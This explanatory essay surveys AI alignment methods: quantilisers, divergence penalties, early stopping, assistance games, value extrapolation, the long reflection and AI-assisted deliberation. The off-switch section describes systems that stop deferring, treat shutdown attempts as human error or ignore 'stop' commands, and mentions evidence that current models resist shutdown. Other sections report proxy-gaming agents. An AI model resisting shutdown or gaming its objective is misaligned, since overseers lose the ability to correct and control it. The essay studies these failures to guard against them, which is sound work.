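When Microsoft announced its superintelligence team in November 2025, it said it would accept less than maximum capability in order to put human control first (Albergotti, 2025, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*).

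Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as concerned with character and virtue. He thinks the contrast has grown, because OpenAI's October version dropped instructions to be curious and to love humanity. OpenAI said it was removing guidance on style, but he objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

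The disagreement is partly about what a model should do in situations its instructions don't cover. A model with good character might behave well, but if its training had given it a slightly wrong idea of goodness, it would act on that idea in those same situations. A model that mainly follows intent would be more likely to stop and ask, but it would have less to guide it if nobody answered. These documents describe what developers want, so they cannot show which kind of model is safer in practice.

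### How much understanding intent requires

One objection is that nobody can follow intent without some grasp of values. Suppose someone asks a system to get them a table at a fully booked restaurant. They do not tell it not to cancel a stranger's reservation, because they expect it to know that. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* acknowledges that models need to understand "human intentions and values" to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly cover.

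Which effects on the world are large or dangerous depends on what people care about, so a system told to avoid such effects would still need to know something about human values. For example, levelling an empty hill moves far more material than cutting a car's brake cable. A system that minimised the amount of material it moved would cut the cable rather than level the hill.

According to Mowshowitz, users could not override OpenAI's rule about controlling side effects until the October version. If users decide which side effects are acceptable, the model needs less information about values. But side effects often fall on people who did not give the instruction and may not know about it.

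The best reply to the objection is that a safe assistant needs only a partial understanding of human values. It has to recognise what nearly everyone would find unacceptable and ask about anything doubtful, but it does not have to know exactly how much freedom is worth giving up for how much health. Language models already seem to have most of the knowledge such an assistant needs. A system that decided the whole future by its own account of human values would also have to be right about unusual cases, on which people disagree or have no opinion yet.

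Asking people when a choice comes up also reduces how much they have to specify in advance. In Marklund and colleagues' example, waiting to see which situation arose cut the minimum information needed from 2.3 million bits to about 2.33 bits.

A system that asks people what they want, instead of understanding their values beforehand, still has to know when to ask. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day cannot check each one with a person, and it will not ask about a choice if it does not realise that the choice matters. It therefore needs some understanding of people's values to know when to ask.

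The answer can also depend on how the system asks. Suppose a system can predict that its user will approve a plan if they hear the benefits first and reject it if they hear the risks first. The system can then determine the user's answer by choosing the order, even if everything it says is true. It could ask how the user wants the information presented, but the reply might also depend on the wording. This hardly matters for everyday requests, but it matters much more when someone asks for advice about what to value, because they may have no settled view for the system to follow.

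Following a person's intent also doesn't fix a bad target that the person has chosen. If a university dean asks a capable system to raise a department's publication count, the system may understand perfectly that the dean cares about good research. It can warn that the count is a poor measure, and a thoughtful dean might then choose a better one. But if the dean insists, an obedient system will pursue the count far more effectively than the department's staff could. The dean can still change the target if somebody notices in time that the research is getting worse.

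## Optimising less and correcting the goal along the way

The damage a bad target does before someone changes it depends on how hard the system optimises for it and how long that person takes to notice the problem. Designers can address both by limiting how far a system pursues a goal they know to be faulty and by revising the goal while the system runs.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

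Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a system called a quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It needs a trusted set of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. The quantiliser ranks these actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. With q at 100%, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximiser limited to actions a person might take.

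Suppose one ordinary action in 10,000 does serious harm. In the worst case, all the harmful actions have proxy scores high enough to fall within the top fraction. A quantiliser with q at 10% draws from the top tenth of the actions, so it picks each of them ten times as often as the person would, and the risk of harm is at most 0.1%. With q at 0.1%, the risk could be as high as 10%. In general, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the ordinary level.

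Gans's example of a language model with three possible answers illustrates the bound. The rare answer, which the model gives 2% of the time, has the highest reward but the lowest quality. The next table shows the results of applying a quantiliser to that model.

| q | Share of rare answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 2% | 0.743 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.880 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.850 |
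| 10% | 20% | 0.800 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.700 |
| 2% | 100% | 0.400 |

Mild selection removes the mediocre answers and makes the rare ones only slightly more common. Once q falls to 5%, the answers are worse than with no selection. The bound holds at every q, but a designer has to choose q, which requires some idea of how often ordinary behaviour goes wrong.

The bound limits benefits as well as harms. If only one human plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q at 0.1% has at most a one-in-a-million chance of choosing it. A quantiliser does roughly as well as the best of 1/q attempts by a person, so it suits tasks that people can already do fairly well but want to do better.

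MIRI describes further weaknesses of quantilisers. They behave poorly in repeated games because the increases in likelihood multiply with each decision. With q at 10%, a quantiliser can make a given action ten times as likely in one decision, and a given sequence of ten actions ten billion times as likely. A designer can avoid this by applying the quantiliser once, to whole plans, but then needs a trusted set of whole plans. The method also depends heavily on what is in the set. If people in some job routinely cut corners, a quantiliser that learned from them will cut corners too, and more often if doing so raises the score.

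### When the guarantee fails

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides performance into the part the proxy measures and the part it leaves out. Taylor's guarantee applies when there is a limit to how much better an action can be than its proxy score suggests. In that case, no strategy has a better guarantee than a quantiliser with a suitable q.

Without such a limit, good behaviour on average is weak evidence of safety. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have an unstated benefit of 100 and the other half an unstated cost of 100, so that ordinary behaviour looks harmless overall. If the costly actions happen to have the higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with q at 50% will choose only costly actions. Carey proves that when unstated benefits and costs can both be arbitrarily large, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

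Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. A system that maximised the proxy leaned over and fell. In a pinball game, a maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilisers beat the maximisers in all three tasks.

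On the hopping task, a quantiliser with q at 1% did much better than simply imitating the recordings, but on pinball and a driving task, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. A real quantiliser has to learn from a limited number of recordings, and the network it trains on the best of them copies them imperfectly. The resulting errors can outweigh the benefit of selecting the best recordings.

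### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

A designer can also let the system optimise freely but subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, an existing way of behaving that people find acceptable. Chatbot developers already do this, with the original language model as the base. The Goldilocks theorem shows that some amount of optimisation pressure on some proxy will help, but not how much.

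*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more specific guarantee. It starts from how people choose a proxy. In a traffic simulation, a designer who wants shorter journeys might reward self-driving cars for raising the average speed on the road, because when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The cars then learn to block the slip road onto the motorway, which speeds up the motorway traffic but leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal traffic gave no information about what would happen if cars did.

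Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and let g be how much a new policy raises the proxy. Measuring gains in standard deviations, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's. For each pair of situation and action, we divide how often it occurs under the new policy by how often it occurs under the base policy. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, minus one. A quantiliser that draws from the top tenth of actions makes each of them ten times as common, so its χ² is 9.

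Suppose the correlation r is 0.8. A policy with a χ² of 1 that raises the proxy by 0.9 must raise the true reward by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375. If further training increases the proxy gain to 1.1 but χ² to 4, the lower bound falls to (1.1 − 1.2) / 0.8, or −0.125. The true reward may still have gone up, but the formula no longer rules out a loss. A designer who knows r can calculate these bounds without measuring the true reward of the new policy.

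The usual penalty for chatbots, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is more lenient than χ² towards very unusual behaviour because it takes the logarithm of how much more common the behaviour has become. If something becomes a thousand times as common as before, that ratio counts as about 7 in the Kullback–Leibler divergence and as 1,000 in χ².

The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to single actions or to the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual blood sugar levels prevented this.

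The table gives the true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues measured in four simulations. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −2.28. For the chatbot, the "true" reward came from a larger reward model.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
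| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty turned a large loss into a gain every time. In traffic and diabetes care, it achieved roughly 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In pandemic policy, where the proxy left out the political damage some decisions cause, it achieved only 11%. A good pandemic policy probably differed too much from the base policy for a penalised system to find it.

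These figures slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well would have less need for a proxy. The theory recommends a strength, but that strength depends on r, which people can estimate only by judging a sample of ordinary behaviour.

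### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues also worked out when to stop optimising a proxy. Their rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward. The system stops when the proxy's rise per step falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rise.

In the field, the proxy increases to the north-east and the true reward increases to the north, so θ is 45° and sin θ is about 0.71. While the walker heads north-east, the proxy rises at its full rate. Along a fence that runs two steps east for every step south, it rises at 0.32 of that rate, which is below 0.71, so the walker stops at the fence. Stopping is right because following the fence would lower the true reward.

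But suppose the fence ran two steps north for every step west. The proxy would again rise at 0.32 of the full rate and the walker would stop, although following this fence would have raised the true reward. The walker knows only that the true direction is within 45° of north-east. It could be due east, and then following the fence would lower the true reward. The rule stops the walker as soon as continuing would lower the true reward for at least one direction within the 45° limit.

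In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the early-stopping rule prevented over-optimisation every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments. Stopping early therefore makes most sense where a fall would be very harmful. The rule also fails if the designer sets θ too low, which is likely when the designer has badly misjudged the proxy.

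The researchers suggest that a system treat the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward. If people then learn that this reward lies to the north, the walker can safely continue along the second fence.

A different restriction would let the system optimise fully but forbid it to change anything that the proxy leaves out. In Neth's example, with happiness x and beauty y both starting at 3, a system that had to leave y alone would raise x to 3.58 and stop. True utility would be 6.58, very close to the maximum of 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this restriction, every gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in true utility. But the system has to know what to leave alone, and the proxy omits these features because people could not list or measure them.

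### Replacing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let a person check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

This alone guarantees nothing, because a system might destroy a huge amount of some unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources. It may reduce beauty, but only to free resources for increasing happiness.

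The person then chooses a proxy using each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility rises for each unit of the budget spent on that feature. In Neth's example, once the system has used up the spare budget, x is 3.58 and y is 3. Each extra unit of a feature uses more of the budget than the last, so a small increase in y now uses two thirds as much as the same increase in x. Both features count equally towards true utility, so y is more sensitive. The person should switch the proxy from x to y, then back to x once y has overtaken it. If the checks are frequent enough, the world stays near the best point, where both features are 3.32.

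With more features, a stronger result is available. The person puts only the most and the least sensitive features into the proxy, with the correct trade-off between them, and the system holds everything else still. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best possible state. Suppose their service that recommends content, with its four equally important features, starts like this:

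| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After trading revenue against diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| After trading engagement quality against well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Two proxies, each covering half of the features, reach the optimum that no fixed pair could reach.

Neth objects that this strategy assumes away the problem. People must be able to measure every feature, since any of them may have to go into the proxy. They must also know the sensitivities, which depend on true utility, and the system has to hold the remaining features constant. Neth asks why people would use a proxy if they could do all this. The convergence result also relies on Compactness, which Neth rejects as too strong.

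Local questions are easier to answer than global ones. A manager may be unable to write down the value of every combination of revenue and diversity but still know that the service has plenty of revenue and too little diversity. The proof needs exact answers, but rough ones would often be enough to improve the outcome. Asking local questions does not help with features that nobody can measure at all.

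Neth's own proposal, "chill optimization", is less demanding. People construct the best proxy they can and let the system pursue it. They have a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, though they do not measure true utility. When things get worse, they stop the system, look for a better proxy and start again.

This strategy may never reach the best state. It might not even improve on the starting point, because things could get worse immediately. But it prevents a long decline, and it resembles what sensible governments do with a failing policy. Neth adds that laws and institutions sometimes keep a policy going after everyone can see it has failed.

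### A race between two rates

Any plan to correct a system along the way depends on how fast the system changes the world and how fast people notice and respond. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, improvement is guaranteed only if the system cannot change the world too much between checks. The most it can change is its speed multiplied by the time between checks, so a system that works twice as fast needs checks twice as often.

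In Neth's example, true utility starts at 6 and declines once the system has used up the spare budget. Suppose people take six months from that point to notice the decline and stop the system. The table shows what they find.

| Fall in y per month | y after six months | True utility when the system stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.46 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 6.28 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.81 |

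If the same people take the same time to respond, a slow system leaves the world better off and a fast one leaves it worse off. If they cut their response time to three months, the system in the third row would do no more damage than the one in the second row.

The baseline people use for comparison also matters. When y has fallen to 2, true utility is 6, the same as at the start. Someone who compared the world only with its starting point would see no reason to stop, even though true utility had been falling for some time. By y = 1, true utility is down to 5.17 and this comparison shows a loss. Someone who compared each check with the previous one would notice the decline much sooner. But someone who could detect only a drop of 0.5 or more would still see nothing wrong until y was about 2.1.

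Limiting optimisation makes it easier to correct the goal. A penalty or a tight limit on each step slows the system down, which gives people more time to notice that the proxy is failing. More frequent checks also help, as long as the effects are visible when people look.

Neth points out that they may not be, and the German forests are an example. When effects lag behind their causes, people respond to damage caused years ago while more is already on its way, so stopping the system at the first sign of trouble is too late to prevent it.

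People may also misjudge why true utility changes. It might fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile group while the system is doing good, and stopping the system would make things worse. An economic boom could also hide harm that the system does. In a narrow setting, people can separate these causes, for example by using the system in some hospitals but not others and comparing the two groups. If a system affects the whole world, there is no unaffected group to compare.

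Value capture can distort the check as well, because people whose values have shifted towards the proxy will think that things are improving.

### Systems that are unsure of the goal

The schemes above rely entirely on people to notice when the goal needs correcting. In an assistance game, the system also tries to find out what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced one version in 2016, called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

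A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant starts by assigning a probability to each of a range of possible goals. It watches what the person does, raises the probability of goals that would explain those actions, and takes its remaining uncertainty into account when choosing its own actions. Its success depends on the person's real goal rather than their approval, so it gains nothing by deceiving them.

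Such an assistant asks a question when it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by asking. Suppose that placing the right block in a building earns 1 point, placing the wrong one loses 1, and asking a question loses 0.1. If the assistant is 60% sure which block the person wants, acting at once earns 0.2 points on average and asking first earns 0.9. Once it is more than 95% sure, acting at once earns more. A chatbot trained to produce highly rated single answers has no such reason to ask, because the question may get a poor rating.

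For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. Each correct change to the building earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action, using one network to predict what the person will do next and which changes will earn points, and a search algorithm to plan with those predictions.

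A simulated person working alone completed 71% of a house in 200 building actions. With the new assistant, they completed 80% together, and the person needed only 158 actions. The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as a skilled human partner. In one game, it built the walls too high. After the player broke a single block, the assistant worked out the correct height and removed the other extra blocks.

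That one correction replaced many because houses have structure. If all 10^400 goals were equally likely, picking out one would take more than 1,300 yes-or-no answers. But walls usually have the same height along their length, so a single block gives information about dozens of others. This supports the earlier suspicion that people can specify a complicated goal with little information if its parts are connected.

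The game is easier than real life in two respects. First, the player has an exact plan to follow, whereas people often have not worked out what they want, so the assistant may have no hidden goal to discover. Second, the assistant needs a model of how people act on their goals, and for building houses, Laidlaw and colleagues could train one on examples of people building. For values in general, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies, because an assistant with the wrong model of human mistakes will draw the wrong conclusions from people's behaviour.

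### Learning values with fewer mistakes

The faster a system learns what people value, the less harm it does while learning. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether it helps if the system already agrees with people about which things are similar. For example, if a robot steals a sweet and the owner objects, the robot should conclude that it must not steal a purse either, but it will do so only if it regards the two acts as similar.

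The researchers collected human ratings of the morality of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and of how similar the actions were to one another. They then collected similarity ratings for the same pairs of actions from a range of language models and gave each set to a simple learning program. On each of 1,000 turns, the program chose an action and received a score based on the human morality ratings. It could choose from only half of the actions while learning, and the researchers tested it on the other half.

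The closer a language model's similarity ratings were to people's, the higher the program scored, the fewer immoral actions it took while learning, and the better it did on actions it had never tried. The same pattern held for other values, including honesty and fairness. The one exception was judging an action's difficulty, where human-like ratings did not clearly help with new actions, perhaps because difficulty varies so much from person to person.

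When Wynn and colleagues deliberately corrupted the similarity ratings in simulations, a program with poor enough ratings did worse than one that ignored similarity. A system that generalises wrongly learns the wrong lesson from each correction and applies it widely. The study is small, and its ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so it provides little evidence about values on which cultures differ. It does suggest that designers can gain time to correct the goal by improving a system's concepts before it acts, as well as by checking it more often.

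### When an uncertain system stops deferring

People can make any of these corrections only if the system lets them. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model called the off-switch game to argue that a system unsure of people's goals has a reason to let them switch it off.

Suppose a system thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the system instead lets the person decide whether to switch it off, and the person knows which case it is, the action goes ahead only when it is good. That is worth 6 on average, so the system should leave the off switch alone, since the person's decision adds information about the action's value at no loss.

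The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only when e is below 40%. In this example, the system defers as long as the person is less likely than the system to be wrong about the action. A system that is 95% sure the action is good will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 5% of the time.

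The system therefore tends to stop deferring to people as it learns, which is fine if it has learned the right goal. If its range of possible goals leaves out something that people care about, however, it can become confident in a wrong goal, and it will then treat an attempt to switch it off as a human error. Arbital's system, which learned to ignore people shouting "stop", fails in this way. The argument also assumes that the system values information in the way decision theory requires, and developers do not know how to guarantee that in a trained network. Neth's 2025 paper *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* revisits the off-switch game and concludes that the system is not guaranteed to let people switch it off.

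In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting systems to accept shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world. The off-switch calculation suggests that developers should not rely on a system's uncertainty alone to make it accept shutdown. A system that accepts shutdown only when it estimates that doing so is better is least likely to accept it when it is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to shut it down.

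## Slower ways of working out what people value

People who can stop a system still have to decide what it should do instead, and they may have no settled answer. The refinement theorem implies that it is better to work out what one wants before acting, if doing so takes little time or effort and goes well. The theorem doesn't include a method for this, but philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several. They disagree about who should reflect, when the reflection should stop and what should happen to the result.

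### Reflective equilibrium

The best-known method needs only one person, who looks for conflicts between their particular moral judgements and some general principles. Suppose they believe that doctors should always save as many lives as possible, and then imagine a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients. If they are sure the surgeon must not do this, they have to change the principle. In another case they might trust the principle more and give up the judgement.

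The philosopher John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In the wider version of the method, the person also considers rival theories and relevant facts. They stop when their principles and judgements fit together and no argument they know of disturbs the fit, though a new case can start the process again. They then use the result to guide their own choices, or to argue for rules that other people could accept.

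Reflection of this kind makes someone's views consistent, but consistent views can still be wrong. A person who began with cruel judgements might keep them all and find principles to match. Defenders answer that rival theories and new facts give people reasons to revise such views, and that everyone can start only from the judgements they already have. If so, people who start with different judgements may also end with different ones. Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, describes ethics as a continuing negotiation over which intuitions to call values and which to dismiss as biases, and accepts that there may be as many equilibria as individuals. A designer who wanted one goal for an AI system would still have to combine these equilibria.

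### Predicting what people would want

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a way to combine people's values without waiting for anyone to finish reflecting. A powerful AI system would predict what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would do this for all of humanity and adopt the wishes these idealised people shared as its goal. It would not intervene where the predictions diverged or the wishes conflicted.

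Designers who rely on a prediction of what people would think with more knowledge and better arguments do not have to write the values down, or fix the goal at the moral views of their own time. A designer in 1700 who specified values directly might have included an acceptance of slavery, which such a prediction might have left out.

Without superhuman intelligence, it is hard to tell whether the predictions would converge, whether they could converge on only one result, or what that result would be. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an online essay that proposes an alternative, calls the definition "somewhat hand-wavy". According to a remark the essay quotes, Yudkowsky considered his own proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

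Even if every individual's wishes settled down, the result for the group could depend on the order in which the system compared the options. Suppose reflection leaves humanity in three equally large camps. One ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and the last ranks C above A above B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. If the system compares two options by majority and then compares the winner with the third, the option left until last wins.

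| Compared first | Winner | Compared next | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A and C | C |
| B and C | B | B and A | A |
| A and C | C | C and B | B |

Something similar can happen within one person if hearing one argument early makes a later one less convincing. Yudkowsky wanted the system to follow people's own wishes about how to extrapolate, but those wishes may differ too.

His rule of leaving things alone would stop the system from choosing arbitrarily among A, B and C, but it would also stop the system from doing much. Nearly everyone presumably agrees that AI should not kill everyone, but people might agree on very little about how many people should exist or how to share the resources of space. If the system required less agreement before it acted, it could do more, but it would override more people.

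### Values as a product of evolution

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a definition that needs less extrapolation, in which human values are the adaptations evolution gave people for preferring some outcomes over others. These include liking flowers, parks, temperatures around 24°C, honesty and fairness. AI systems that already roughly shared people's goals would do most of the research needed to advance evolutionary psychology, then adjust their own goals to fit what they found. The essay concedes that much of the field today consists of plausible stories that are hard to test.

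Evolved intuitions give only a partial ranking of outcomes. They make it clear that killing all humans is wrong, but give little guidance on how to balance individual freedom against group cohesion, and societies differ on this. Many utility functions fit such a ranking. The essay therefore puts survival and avoiding irreversible choices first, and would let societies differ on much of the rest.

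However, these values evolved in a different environment. A taste for sugar and fat suited hunter-gatherers but now contributes to diabetes and heart disease. A system that learned this taste would need a way to decide whether to serve it or the wish to stay healthy. The essay suggests asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, perhaps extrapolating only up to a certain distance. Extrapolation is therefore still needed where evolved values cause trouble, and somebody has to choose how far to take it.

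Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, had already examined how an evolutionary explanation can undermine a value instead of defining it. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill they once took was designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, learning that natural selection produced a value undermines it in the same way.

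The philosopher Sharon Street used an evolutionary argument against the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks. If natural selection shaped human values without any connection to those truths, a match between the two would be a remarkable coincidence. Street rejects, on scientific grounds, the reply that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths. A simpler explanation is that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not caring for children is good.

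Other debunking arguments have narrower targets. One traces the habit of ranking human interests above those of animals to the tribal loyalties of early humans. A system that used evolution to define human values would count loyalty to one's own group among them, but one that accepted the debunking argument would treat that loyalty's evolutionary origin as a reason to discount it.

Supporters of the evolutionary definition can reply that it describes what humans value, not what is morally true, and that the description can be accurate whatever caused the values. Street likewise thinks that her argument does not apply to theories on which value depends on human attitudes. Dale and Saad doubt that such theories avoid it entirely. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would accept after a certain kind of informed reflection, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If people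 would drop this belief on learning how it evolved, then the evolutionary evidence counts against it even on this theory. Even if evolutionary psychology describes the values people start with, it cannot settle how many of them people should keep after reflection.

### When an AI system meets a debunking argument

Dale and Saad also argue that an AI system that never encountered these arguments in training could encounter one after release and change its values. Hiding the arguments would probably fail, because a capable system could reconstruct them from premises scattered across its training data. Training a system to accept every such argument would be worse, because it would soon abandon the values its developers had given it. It might also reason that its developers, themselves products of evolution, had shaped its values for reasons unconnected with truth.

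Dale and Saad think it is safer for a system to change its values too little than too much. People can correct a system that has kept an outdated value, while a powerful system that wrongly discards a good one may do irreversible harm.

They propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all members agreed. In one illustration, three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a defender of common-sense morality and a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they have good results. Testers would show them invented evidence that people believe early death is bad for evolutionary reasons unrelated to moral truth, then ask them to vote on killing a person, who does not really exist, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would block the killing.

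Suppose each of the three members has a 10% chance of voting for a harmful act. If their errors are independent, all three will do so only 0.1% of the time, but if the same argument fools all three, the risk stays at 10%. Three copies of one model probably share many weaknesses, and Dale and Saad suggest designers could also vary the members' architecture and training data.

Requiring agreement also blocks good actions. If each member independently approves a good action 80% of the time, all three will approve it only 51% of the time. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach suits situations where waiting is safe, unlike driving on a motorway.

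### The long reflection

Under proposals for a long reflection, humanity would delay its most important decisions. William MacAskill introduced the idea in 2018, and Toby Ord developed it in *The Precipice* (2020). People would first reduce the risk of destroying themselves to a low level. They would then use public debate and research in moral philosophy to work out what kind of future is best, and act on their conclusions only after that, doing nothing they could not undo in the meantime.

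Ord thought the rest of life could continue during this process. Before each irreversible step, people would need enough confidence in the broad direction, but they would not need to have completed the process.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a long reflection would need a worldwide authority able to forbid change. If one group could start settling other star systems while everyone else was still debating, the debate might decide very little, so the authority would have to restrain every such group until the reflection ended. An authority strong enough to do that could also suppress the disagreement that good reflection needs, or refuse to give up its power at the end. The result could be lock-in, which supporters of a long reflection most want to avoid.

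One reply is that the authority would have to forbid only irreversible steps. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959, has kept military bases off a continent without a world government. But nobody has had much to gain from breaking that treaty, whereas the first group to claim the resources of space might gain an enormous amount. People would also have to agree on which steps are irreversible.

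In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thought a full long reflection unlikely, but argued that people could aim for a more modest goal, a "morally exploratory" world in which many ways of living coexist and better moral ideas can win people over. This requires less central control than a general pause but gives weaker protection, because one society could still take an irreversible step that affected all the others.

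*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a self-described highly speculative blog post, applies a similar idea to AI. It proposes that an AI system uphold a constitution protecting the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, along with a minimum level of welfare for beings whose welfare already matters. Developers would not give the system a final account of the good or make it unconditionally obedient to anyone. This removes the need to decide when reflection is complete, but someone must still decide whose welfare matters and how high to set the minimum. Those choices could be as hard to revise as any others that a powerful system enforces.

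### How long reflection has to take

Estimates of the time needed for a long reflection have fallen sharply. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, quotes MacAskill's early suggestion of "10 billion people, debating and working on these issues for 10,000 years". In another interview that year, MacAskill mentioned a million years. Torges's impression is that people in the field now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months, because they expect AI to do most of the intellectual work.

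Torges thinks this conflates learning with becoming. Learning means coming to hold more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously wherever there are facts to find. Becoming means changing what one values, which still happens at a human pace. For example, an AI system could tell someone in an afternoon everything researchers know about how having children changes people, but the person might come to care about different things only after years of raising a child.

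How much this slows reflection depends on what reflection is for. If moral questions have right answers, and people would accept them on hearing the evidence, faster learning might be nearly enough. If the aim is for people to come to hold values and act on them, predicting those values correctly is not enough, because a prediction does not make people adopt them.

### Deliberation that researchers have tried

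Researchers have tested much shorter forms of reflection. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans for *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). They chose three divisive questions that a person might ask a chatbot, including a request for advice about an abortion, and asked participants what the chatbot should consider in answering.

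The researchers used a language model to interview each participant and look for the values behind their slogans. Someone who began by saying that abortion is wrong might, after a few questions, say that a good adviser would help the woman find people she trusts. Participants then looked at pairs of values and judged whether a person who moved from one to the other had become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a moral graph, with arrows from each value to those that participants considered wiser in a given situation. The process ended after participants voted, and the researchers proposed that developers use the values at the end of the arrows to train models.

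About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not ranked wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about an abortion often ranked at the top, although the researchers had not marked anyone as an expert. As with the arborist and the baker, people who disagreed about a conclusion could sometimes agree once they had said what they cared about. But these figures measure satisfaction with a short process in one country, and people can be satisfied with a process that gives a poor answer.

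*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a larger series of experiments with more than 5,000 participants in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted possible statements of the group's shared view, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. Members criticised the top-ranked statement, the system revised it, and they chose between the versions.

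Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms as well as the majority's view. The preference was modest, but software can serve thousands of groups at once, far more than trained human mediators can.

The system selects statements for predicted approval, which is only a proxy for a view the group has thought through. A vague statement might win approval by leaving out the disagreement. Members can also converge on something false, since the system did not check their facts. Having members criticise each draft protects somewhat against vagueness, but less against mistakes they all share.

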